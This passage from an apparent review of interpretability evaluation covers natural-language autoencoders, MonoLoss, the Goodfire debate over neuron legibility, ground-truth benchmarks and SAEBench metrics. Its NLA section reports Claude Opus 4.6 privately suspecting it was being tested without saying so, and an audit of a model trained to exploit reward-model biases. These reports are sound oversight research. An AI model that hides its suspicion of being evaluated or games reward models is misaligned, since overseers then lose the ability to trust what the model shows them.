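Other measures only partly tracked reconstruction. The team devised five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, and explanations improved on all of them during training, sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Meanwhile, the writing got worse, and the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat at what the team calls a substantial level. The Opus 4.6 NLA also had worse reconstruction than the NLAs for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret, but it is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by variance explained.

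The false claims tend to be close to the truth. For example, an explanation of a text about historical Korean records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All of these checks concern the input text, which anyone can read, but explanations of what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked against such a text.

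Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on experiments for claims of that kind. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced references to rabbits in an explanation with references to mice, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. The intervention succeeded about half of the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The explanation had evidently captured something that affected the rhyme, though the team suggests several reasons why the effect was incomplete, including imperfect reconstruction.

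They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without mentioning it. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any explanation expressed such a suspicion. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 responses, both in conversations about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. They recommend using the rate to compare conditions and warn against taking it as the probability that the model believes it is in a test. The threshold of one token in 50 is arbitrary, and requiring two would lower the rates.

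The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to train AI systems, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to find the root cause of this behavior, which was that the model had learned about the biases from documents in its training data. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to any of that data. SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. They had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

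This result is better evidence of usefulness than any reconstruction figure, but it comes from one target model, and some choices favoured the NLA. The team started the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, as they would in a real audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases. They also widened the grading rules to credit agents that found the cause in the model's activations, because earlier rules had under-credited such reports. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the reward-model idea. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, or help when agents could search just the early training documents, where the answer was easy to find.

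### Training on the score itself

An NLA is trained on reconstruction, and researchers then check the readability of its text separately. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead includes an interpretability score in the training of SAEs for image models. It builds on MonoScore, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced in *Sparse autoencoders learn monosemantic features in vision-language models* (2025) and checked against human judgements.

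MonoScore needs no written explanation. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, using an image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector. If *aₙ* is the latent's activity on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *sₙₘ* is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images *n* and *m*, then

MonoScore = Σ *aₙ aₘ sₙₘ* / Σ *aₙ aₘ*

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1 on two pictures of polar bears, 0.5 on a football match and 0 on everything else. The bears have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the match. The score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55. If activity on the match drops to 0.1, the score rises to 0.78.

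With 65,536 images there are more than two billion pairs, and computing the score took 25 minutes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut. If *hₙ* is the vector for image *n*, scaled to length 1, then

‖Σ *aₙ hₙ*‖² = Σ *aₙ*² + 2 × (the top half of the fraction)

The denominator is computed the same way from the sum of the activities. One pass through the images collects these sums, and the computation took 1.2 seconds, fast enough to run at every training step. At each step, the team added 1 minus the average score to the SAE's usual loss.

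Scores rose in nearly every configuration. For one type of SAE on features from CLIP, an image model, the average MonoScore went from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance explained fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%. Because training now rewards higher scores, these gains mainly show that the optimisation worked. An SAE might raise its score by exploiting quirks of the image encoder, and MonoScore can't detect this because it uses similarities from the same encoder. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest combining several encoders in future work.

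They saw one clear case of overfitting, when they used the loss to fine-tune image classifiers. Applying the loss directly made the model settle on a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They avoided this by adding another layer and applying the loss there.

The class purity result is more informative because MonoLoss doesn't train on that measure. Each image in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, has one class label, and a latent's purity is the fraction of its activating images that share the most common label. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of image model and SAE, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723, so the gains are unlikely to be only an artefact of the encoder.

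Purity has its own bias towards narrow latents, since a latent that fires on a single image has a purity of 1. In the fine-tuning experiments, a unit trained without the new loss fired on 2,837 images, while a unit of the same MonoScore rank trained with it fired on 73. The narrower unit looks cleaner, but a unit that perfectly detected a general property such as "furry" would score lower on both purity and MonoScore. Training on MonoScore could remove general features because their examples look too different from one another.

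### The Goodfire claim about neurons

What counts as one meaning became a public argument in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2023 OpenAI study, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for the AI company Goodfire. He argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In his view, most neurons in modern models are understandable without an SAE, and what looked like superposition was mostly a neuron generalising from one thing to related things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

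Cammarata's most quoted evidence is an estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two sides, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

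Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activity and on what the reader accepts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. In small samples of poles that he examined more closely, looking only at strong activity, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much. He had removed the score from a draft, but put one back because early reviewers felt unanchored without even a rough number.

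The essay contrasts this picture with the 1.7% from his earlier project, which he describes as that project's most generous measure. News reports repeated both figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review on his newsletter thezvi, called the essay good work but wrote that there had been no "apples-to-apples jump" from one figure to the other, though it is easy to read them as a fifty-fold improvement.

The two figures differ in model, unit, tools and definition of success. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, which removes one of these differences, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

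| Model | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An explanation whose predictions score above 0.7 | 1.7% of all neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A neuron judged to have one main meaning | About 70% of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | A pole judged to have one main job | Roughly 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools, a different definition, or both, but the effects of the two can't be separated using these figures. The model is the same, so the rise can't come from a more legible model. Sampling error is also too small to explain it, at about 4 percentage points either way for a sample of 500.

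The definitions measure different things. A neuron might have one clear function but a lot of weak activity that its explanation doesn't predict. If predicted and actual activity correlate at 0.6, the neuron fails the 2023 test and passes the 2026 one. The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text could pass the 2023 test and fail the 2026 one if its explanation listed all four. To compare the years fairly, researchers would have to apply the 2023 score to explanations from the new tools, or have people judge the 2023 neurons by the new definition with the old tools.

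Critics also objected to the new definition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the stricter tests with Huang and colleagues, considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

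A made-up example in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author is sympathetic to Cammarata, shows how much room a loose definition leaves for interpretation. A neuron fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone suggests that they are all made in Italy. This could be a real insight or a coincidence that a patient reader found afterwards, because almost any five things have something in common. Researchers can tell which by testing new predictions. If "made in Italy" is right, the neuron should also fire on Italian goods that nobody had looked at yet, but not on the same goods from elsewhere.

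Cammarata has evidence of this sort for the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to Hindustan Times, it also fires on pool tables, but not on a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The face and the shell are close to the near misses that a good detection test needs. This neuron would probably get a low MonoScore if the encoder grouped pictures by the objects in them. But one well-tested neuron can't support a claim about 90% of poles.

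In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, reported a fuller test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another model in the same family. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the passages it didn't fire on were random text. This is the easier version of detection, in which "mentions of planets" would get a perfect score for a Mercury latent, so the result shows that the descriptions identify the right general area, but not how exact they are.

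Two other results in the paper are harder to get with vague descriptions. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that a description includes something the neuron responds to, but the description may still omit other triggers. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

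They defend the focus on strong activity by showing that weak activity has little effect on the model. In the parts of the network that the model selects for each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations and set the rest to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token. A bigger model may therefore have cleaner neurons on average but require researchers to read far more of them to understand a single prediction.

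Nanda has a similar worry about completeness. He told Hindustan Times that even if people can make sense of some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could combine with others to play a part in a harmful plan. The choice of text adds to the difficulty. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people turned to interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so it is important to know whether the Goodfire results depend on the prompts tested. BERT's neuron 221 gives reason for concern, because it seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text.

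The number of functions a neuron has also depends on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata's general view. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so an auditor who relied on it could easily conclude that the neuron has two separate functions, even though it has the same effect on the output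 in both cases.

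## Tests where the correct features are known

Disputes such as the one over the "John" neuron are hard to settle because nobody has a list of what a language model represents. Researchers can instead test a method where they do have such a list and check how much of it the method finds. They can generate artificial activations, study a model trained on a game with exact rules, or label the facts that matter for one narrow task. Each test relies on an assumption about which features are correct, and that assumption is harder to defend when the data are more realistic.

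### Invented activations

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the first approach in 2022, a year before Anthropic's one-layer study used toy models as one of its four signals. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, where they worked, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about five of these directions at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The team therefore assumed that every feature is a single fixed direction, that few are active at once, and that the activations contain nothing else.

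An SAE can learn the right directions in any order, so the researchers needed a score that ignores order. For each true feature, they found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to it, then averaged these similarities. This is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*dᵢ*, *wⱼ*)

Here *dᵢ* is one of the *N* true directions and *wⱼ* is one of the learned ones. Suppose there are two true features and two latents:

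| | Latent at (0.96, 0.28) | Latent at (0.60, 0.80) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature at (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| True feature at (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The MMCS is (0.96 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.88. Adding a third latent at (0.80, 0.60), which matches neither feature well, would leave the score at 0.88 because MMCS counts only the best match for each feature. The researchers acknowledged that it therefore misses redundant copies. One latent can also be the best match for several features. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to both, so a dictionary containing only such mixtures would score 0.71 without recovering any feature. Random directions in 256 dimensions would score only about 0.19, so 0.71 could easily be mistaken for partial success.

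The SAEs recovered the true features almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought that an SAE might learn directions that reconstruct the data well but differ from the true ones. That did happen when the penalty was too weak.

They then looked for signs of good recovery that don't require knowing the true features. In the artificial data, some latents stopped activating when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. Near the right penalty, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat before jumping. Dictionaries of different sizes were most similar when the smaller one was about the right size.

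None of these signs were clear on a real six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. No latents died even in the largest dictionary, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The Conjecture team couldn't tell whether the dictionaries were too small, the training was too short or the activations were unlike their artificial data. One of them later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training. Other researchers reproduced the artificial-data result in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) and described the original method as struggling on real models.

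### Chess and Othello

Language models trained on board games produce real activations, and researchers can check the features they extract against the exact state of the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from chess and the other from Othello, a game in which players capture each other's discs. Karvonen had trained the chess model in earlier work, and another team had trained the Othello model. The lists never show the board, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and simple probes can read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations.

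The researchers assumed that a good SAE should have latents for each type of piece on each square. This gives 768 properties for chess (12 types of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. For chess, they added strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned and which squares are under threat.

Researchers used two scores. For coverage, they took the highest F1 score that any latent achieved in detecting each property, then averaged these scores across properties. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find every latent that was right at least 95% of the time when it indicated a property. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents was active, and calculated F1 for each board as a whole.

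The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and five latents each fire on a different 20 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, and so is the coverage for this property. Together the five latents find the knight every time, so the reconstruction is perfect. In the real SAEs, many latents fired on combinations such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3, which helps explain why reconstruction was so much higher than coverage:

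| Best score | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives 0.41 and 0.67 for what appears to be the same chess measurement and doesn't explain the difference, so the chess figures are less certain than they look. With either value, the probes show that the activations contain information about the board that the SAEs' latents don't capture. Low coverage is weaker evidence of a fault, because it is a problem only if the right features are single squares rather than combinations of pieces.

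A poor list of features can make a good SAE look bad. Earlier work found that researchers could use linear probes to recover the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" but not "white" and "black". Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before white's move, when "mine" always means white. Their test could also have been too easy, because at the start of a game a token's position in the sequence is enough to work out where most pieces are. An SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction when the researchers counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left those pieces out.

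The new scores partly agreed with the usual ones. Both new scores were highest near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where an SAE preserves most of the model's performance with few active latents. But SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on that curve.

The scores also differed on a new training method called *p*-annealing. It replaces the usual penalty, the sum of the latents' activities, with the sum of each activity raised to the power *p*, and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, one latent at strength 10 adds 1.6 to the penalty, while ten latents at strength 1 add 10, so the penalty is much closer to a count of active latents. Standard SAEs trained this way had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs but lower loss recovered.

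### A supervised dictionary for one sentence pattern

Researchers don't know all the correct features for ordinary English, but they can come close for a narrow enough task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out much of how the model does this. Some parts detect the repeated name, and others then copy the remaining one to the output.

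The researchers assumed that three facts about each sentence are enough to describe what the model uses: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. They labelled the sentences with these facts and used the labels to compute a supervised dictionary, whose features correspond to the facts by construction. To test the assumption, they checked whether this dictionary could reproduce and control the model's behaviour. It did both very well, so they used it as the benchmark for SAEs.

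The first of their three tests replaces the activations with the dictionary's copy and measures the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the right and wrong names. Suppose the model gives Mary, the right name, 60% and John 10%, a difference of ln 6 ≈ 1.79, and the copy changes these to 45% and 15%, a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The copy has preserved 61% of the original difference. The researchers also removed what the dictionary captured, leaving only its error. If the dictionary contains what the task needs, the model should then do about as badly as when they replace every activation with the average.

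The second test measures control by using the latents to make the model behave as if the sentence contained a different name. An algorithm removes some of the active latents and adds others that are active on a sentence with the new name. The researchers recorded how many latents it had to change and how large the edit was, because replacing the whole activation would always work. The test doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents, so an SAE can do well with features that the researchers never thought of.

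The third test does involve interpretation. The researchers used F1 scores to measure how closely each latent's firing matched the facts about the sentence, and they allowed for latents that don't correspond to exactly one fact.

SAEs trained on general web text and SAEs trained only on sentences of this type both had interpretable latents for the task. Editing a fact took fewer changes with the specialised SAEs, but neither kind controlled the model as well as the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues also found two faults in the specialised SAEs. When one fact was slightly stronger than another in the activations, the SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one, even if the model used both. They also tended to split a fact with two possible values, such as which name comes first, into many latents with no clear meaning. Both faults also appeared in simple artificial models, so they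 may not be specific to this task.

This approach works only where researchers already understand how the model does the task. Karvonen and colleagues therefore considered it impossible to scale.

### SynthSAEBench

Artificial data are still the only data for which researchers know all the correct features, and by 2026 they had made such data much more elaborate. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active per sample. Each feature is a single direction, as in the 2022 test, but the features depend on each other much more. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a specific feature can fire only if the more general one above it does. Features directly below the same general one exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. Weaker correlations connect features throughout the benchmark.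 The most common features fire on as many as 40% of samples, and the rarest on about 0.05%.

The benchmark has two main scores based on the true features. The first, the mean correlation coefficient, compares directions as MMCS does but pairs each latent with only one feature. Suppose one latent lies halfway between two perpendicular features and a second latent is perpendicular to both. MMCS is 0.71 because it counts the first latent twice, while the mean correlation coefficient is (0.71 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.35. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so the average covers 4,096 pairs, and the 12,288 features left unpaired don't lower the score.

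The second score measures whether latents fire at the right times, which a latent can fail to do even if it points in exactly the right direction. Researchers treat each latent as a detector of the true feature closest to it in direction, calculate its F1 over many samples, and average the results.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at several values of L0, five times each. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both directions and firing but reconstructed the activations poorly. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do the first 512 and the first 2,048, which encourages the SAE to put general features first. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on directions and firing.

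A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. If the first latent is slightly wrong, a small error remains. The next latent may reduce that error only because it happens to point in the right direction, even if its own feature is absent. This is more likely when there are many latents relative to the number of dimensions. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions would remove about 5% of the remaining squared error in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536. An SAE that picks all its latents at once can't correct its errors in this way.

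The researchers tested this explanation by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions were more crowded, and reconstruction got worse for every other kind of SAE but better for Matching Pursuit, whose latents matched the true features less well. On an ordinary language model, where the true features are unknown, the researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

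Even when the true features are known, a single number doesn't capture quality. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from sample to sample, the direction scores improved and the firing scores fell for every kind of SAE. They suggest that very strong activations make a direction easier to find, while very weak ones are hard to tell from noise. Direction scores might matter more for steering a model, while firing scores would matter more for detecting a concept.

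### Photographs with human labels

Researchers can also treat human labels as the correct features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used one set of photographs labelled for 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour and pattern of the breast, and another labelled for 80 kinds of object. They assumed that an interpretable SAE should have latents that match these labels.

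For each label, the researchers found the single latent with the best F1. They also built groups of up to three latents, adding one at a time to cover images that the group still missed. A group counts as active when any of its members is. This helps when an SAE has separate latents for spotted sparrows and spotted thrushes, but grouping a latent for "spotted" with one for "breast" can't capture "spotted breast", because the group would also fire on spotted wings. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did.

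A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, such as responding to the background where spotted birds usually appear. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. Suppose they change a plain breast to a spotted one in 100 pictures. The latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.55 per pair. The latents for "plain" switch off in 50 and on in 5, a net change of −0.45 per pair. The score is the difference, 0.55 − (−0.45) = 1.00, out of a possible 2.

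As controls, the team repeated the measurements on an untrained SAE and on random activations. The label-matching score fell clearly in both cases, and the score for edited pictures fell almost to zero. The average MonoScore, the similarity measure that MonoLoss uses for training, barely changed. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MonoScore measures single latents, not whole SAEs, but the result is a good reason not to use its average as evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

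Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. This was clearest in the TopK SAEs for the bird photographs. Their matching scores rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while their scores on edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a label by accident, and an untrained SAE's matching score also rises with size. The researchers subtracted the untrained SAE's score when they compared dictionaries, but this doesn't correct for latents that learned the wrong cue during training.

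The labels are also incomplete, so a latent for something nobody labelled can't count as correct. Some of the edited pictures contain mistakes. A classifier flagged suspicious pairs for people to check, but when the team reviewed a sample of the bird pairs the classifier hadn't flagged, they rejected 10.7%.

### Whether the results carry over

A good score on chosen concepts is limited evidence even about other concepts in the same model. In the chess study, at least one SAE had a perfect detector for whether the player is in check, which the move list marks with a plus sign. For whether the player could give check on the next move, the best latent had an F1 of 0.54. The probe scored 0.93, so the information was in the model's activations. An SAE trained on a version of the chess model with random weights reached 0.52, so training the chess model made almost no difference to this score. If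 success on one fact about a chess position doesn't carry over to another, success on chess can't show that an SAE will find a language model's representation of deception.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a narrower claim for artificial data, calling SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are linear directions, so they argue that a design that fails on data made to satisfy this assumption is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument holds only if the test can be passed and is easier than a language model in the ways that matter.

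The artificial activations seem to contain enough information to detect the features accurately. Linear probes trained on them detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs, which lacked the probes' advantage of labels, reached only about 0.88.

The second condition is less certain. The SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which makes them more likely to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice because SAEs for language models are also too small. They also made the directions overlap about as much as they would if a model the size of Gemma 2 2B represented a billion features. Nobody knows how many features such a model really represents, so their test could be harder than a language model in this respect. They acknowledge that they don't know how to set the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy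 either.

The main result does not depend much on these guesses. When the researchers changed the overlap, correlations, firing rates and depth of the trees, Matryoshka SAEs generally still did best on the true features and Matching Pursuit SAEs on reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had also reconstructed well but scored poorly on SAEBench's tests of real language models, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew this before they built SynthSAEBench. Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to check several of SAEBench's metrics.

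How much a failure on these tests matters depends on the question. One clear counterexample, even in artificial data, refutes the claim that better reconstruction always means better features. But if someone wants to know which SAE to use on a particular language model, a ranking based on artificial data is only a reason to try one design first. Passing the tests still matters in both cases, because if a method can't find features that fit its assumptions, there is little reason to trust what it finds elsewhere.

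## SAEBench and the 2026 audit of its metrics

By 2024, researchers had many ways to test an SAE, but each came with its own software, and most papers on new designs still relied mainly on reconstruction error and L0. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and their colleagues built *SAEBench* to make a wider comparison easy. After some initial setup, it runs eight tests on any SAE in about two hours on a consumer graphics card.

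The team also trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The kinds were the standard SAE, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, *p*-annealed and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so one token can use more than another. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 targets from 20 to 640. The team trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in the scores.

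Other details of training can still change a result. In the first release of *SAEBench*, in December 2024, standard SAEs had less feature absorption than newer designs. The team then improved its training of standard SAEs, which had the most absorption of all in the March 2025 version. The team believes the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents.

### The eight tests

One of SAEBench's eight evaluations measures the familiar pair of L0 and loss recovered. Another, sparse probing, checks whether a known concept has latents of its own. It uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a product review is positive. For each question, the software picks the one, two or five latents whose average activity differs most between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts. It then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

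The absorption test repeats the first-letter experiment on Gemma, in which a latent for "starts with S" failed to fire on "short". It also counts cases the original experiment missed, where the main latent fires weakly or several latents together represent the first letter.

In the automated interpretability metric, GPT-4o mini describes a latent from examples, then predicts which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of the 14 are random text. If the latent doesn't activate on any of those ten, always answering "no" would be right 71% of the time, so a score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

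The unlearning metric tests whether researchers can use latents to remove a model's dangerous knowledge of biology. They find latents that fire on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and set those latents to a negative value whenever they fire. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided it keeps more than 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history.

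RAVEL tests whether related facts have separate latents. It copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures the intended change, the isolation score measures how well the other facts are preserved, and the main score is their average.

The last two tests come from an earlier paper by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks*. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can use gender to guess the profession. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on balanced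 data reaches 95%, removing the latents has closed 14 points of a 35-point gap, so the SCR score is 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. The software removes the latents that matter most for one profession and compares the accuracy lost by that profession's probe with the average loss for the others. If the probe for attorneys loses 20 points and the other probes lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the software removes. The *SAEBench* paper mainly reports results for 20, but the software tests numbers up to 500. Researchers write these settings as "top-20" or "top-500".

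### Matryoshka SAEs

The team's main finding is that better reconstruction at a given L0 does not reliably bring better results on the other tests. The clearest example is Matryoshka SAEs, which came fifth of the seven kinds on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, they did best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption, and best or nearly best on sparse probing.

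The lead of Matryoshka SAEs grew with dictionary size. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for all seven kinds of SAE. But absorption got clearly worse for every kind except Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most. The team suspects that feature splitting is the cause, and that Matryoshka SAEs may avoid it because their smaller nested dictionaries favour general latents.

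Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others at an L0 above 200, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. The team thinks such a small model represents professions and spelling too weakly for these tests to work well. That may be right, but with only two language models it is hard to rule out that the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage is specific to Gemma.

Other results depended on the test too. *P*-annealed SAEs had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the loss. TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, while SCR scores, which are based on nearly the same idea, showed no such pattern. The team suggests that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into each latent, which would make the concepts harder to separate. But this should lower their SCR scores too.

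### Why there is no total score

The team refused to combine the eight results into one number. People want SAEs for different purposes, and the tests have different scales and different amounts of noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary. Scores that Chanin later measured for two SAEs from Google DeepMind, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, show how much the weighting matters:

| Test | 65,000 latents | 16,000 latents |
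|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.871 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.287 |
| Average of all four | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average without SCR | 0.799 | 0.796 |

Each SAE does better on two tests. The smaller one has the better unweighted average, but only because the two SAEs' scores differ more on SCR than on the other tests. Without SCR, the larger one is very slightly ahead.

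A set of separate scores avoids this problem but is useful only if each score is trustworthy. The team wanted its metrics to be diverse, fast, automatic, reproducible and easy to extend. Those are mostly requirements for good software, and a metric could meet all of them without measuring quality.

### Five requirements and three tests

Chanin, who is also one of SAEBench's authors, examined the metrics themselves in May 2026. He applied his five criteria for a good proxy in three tests, because no single group of SAEs could check them all:

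| Test | Criteria it checks |
|---|---|
| Five runs on one SAE with different random seeds | Same score on repetition |
| Repeated measurements during training | Improvement with training, differences larger than the noise, same ranking across settings |
| 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations | Agreement with true quality |

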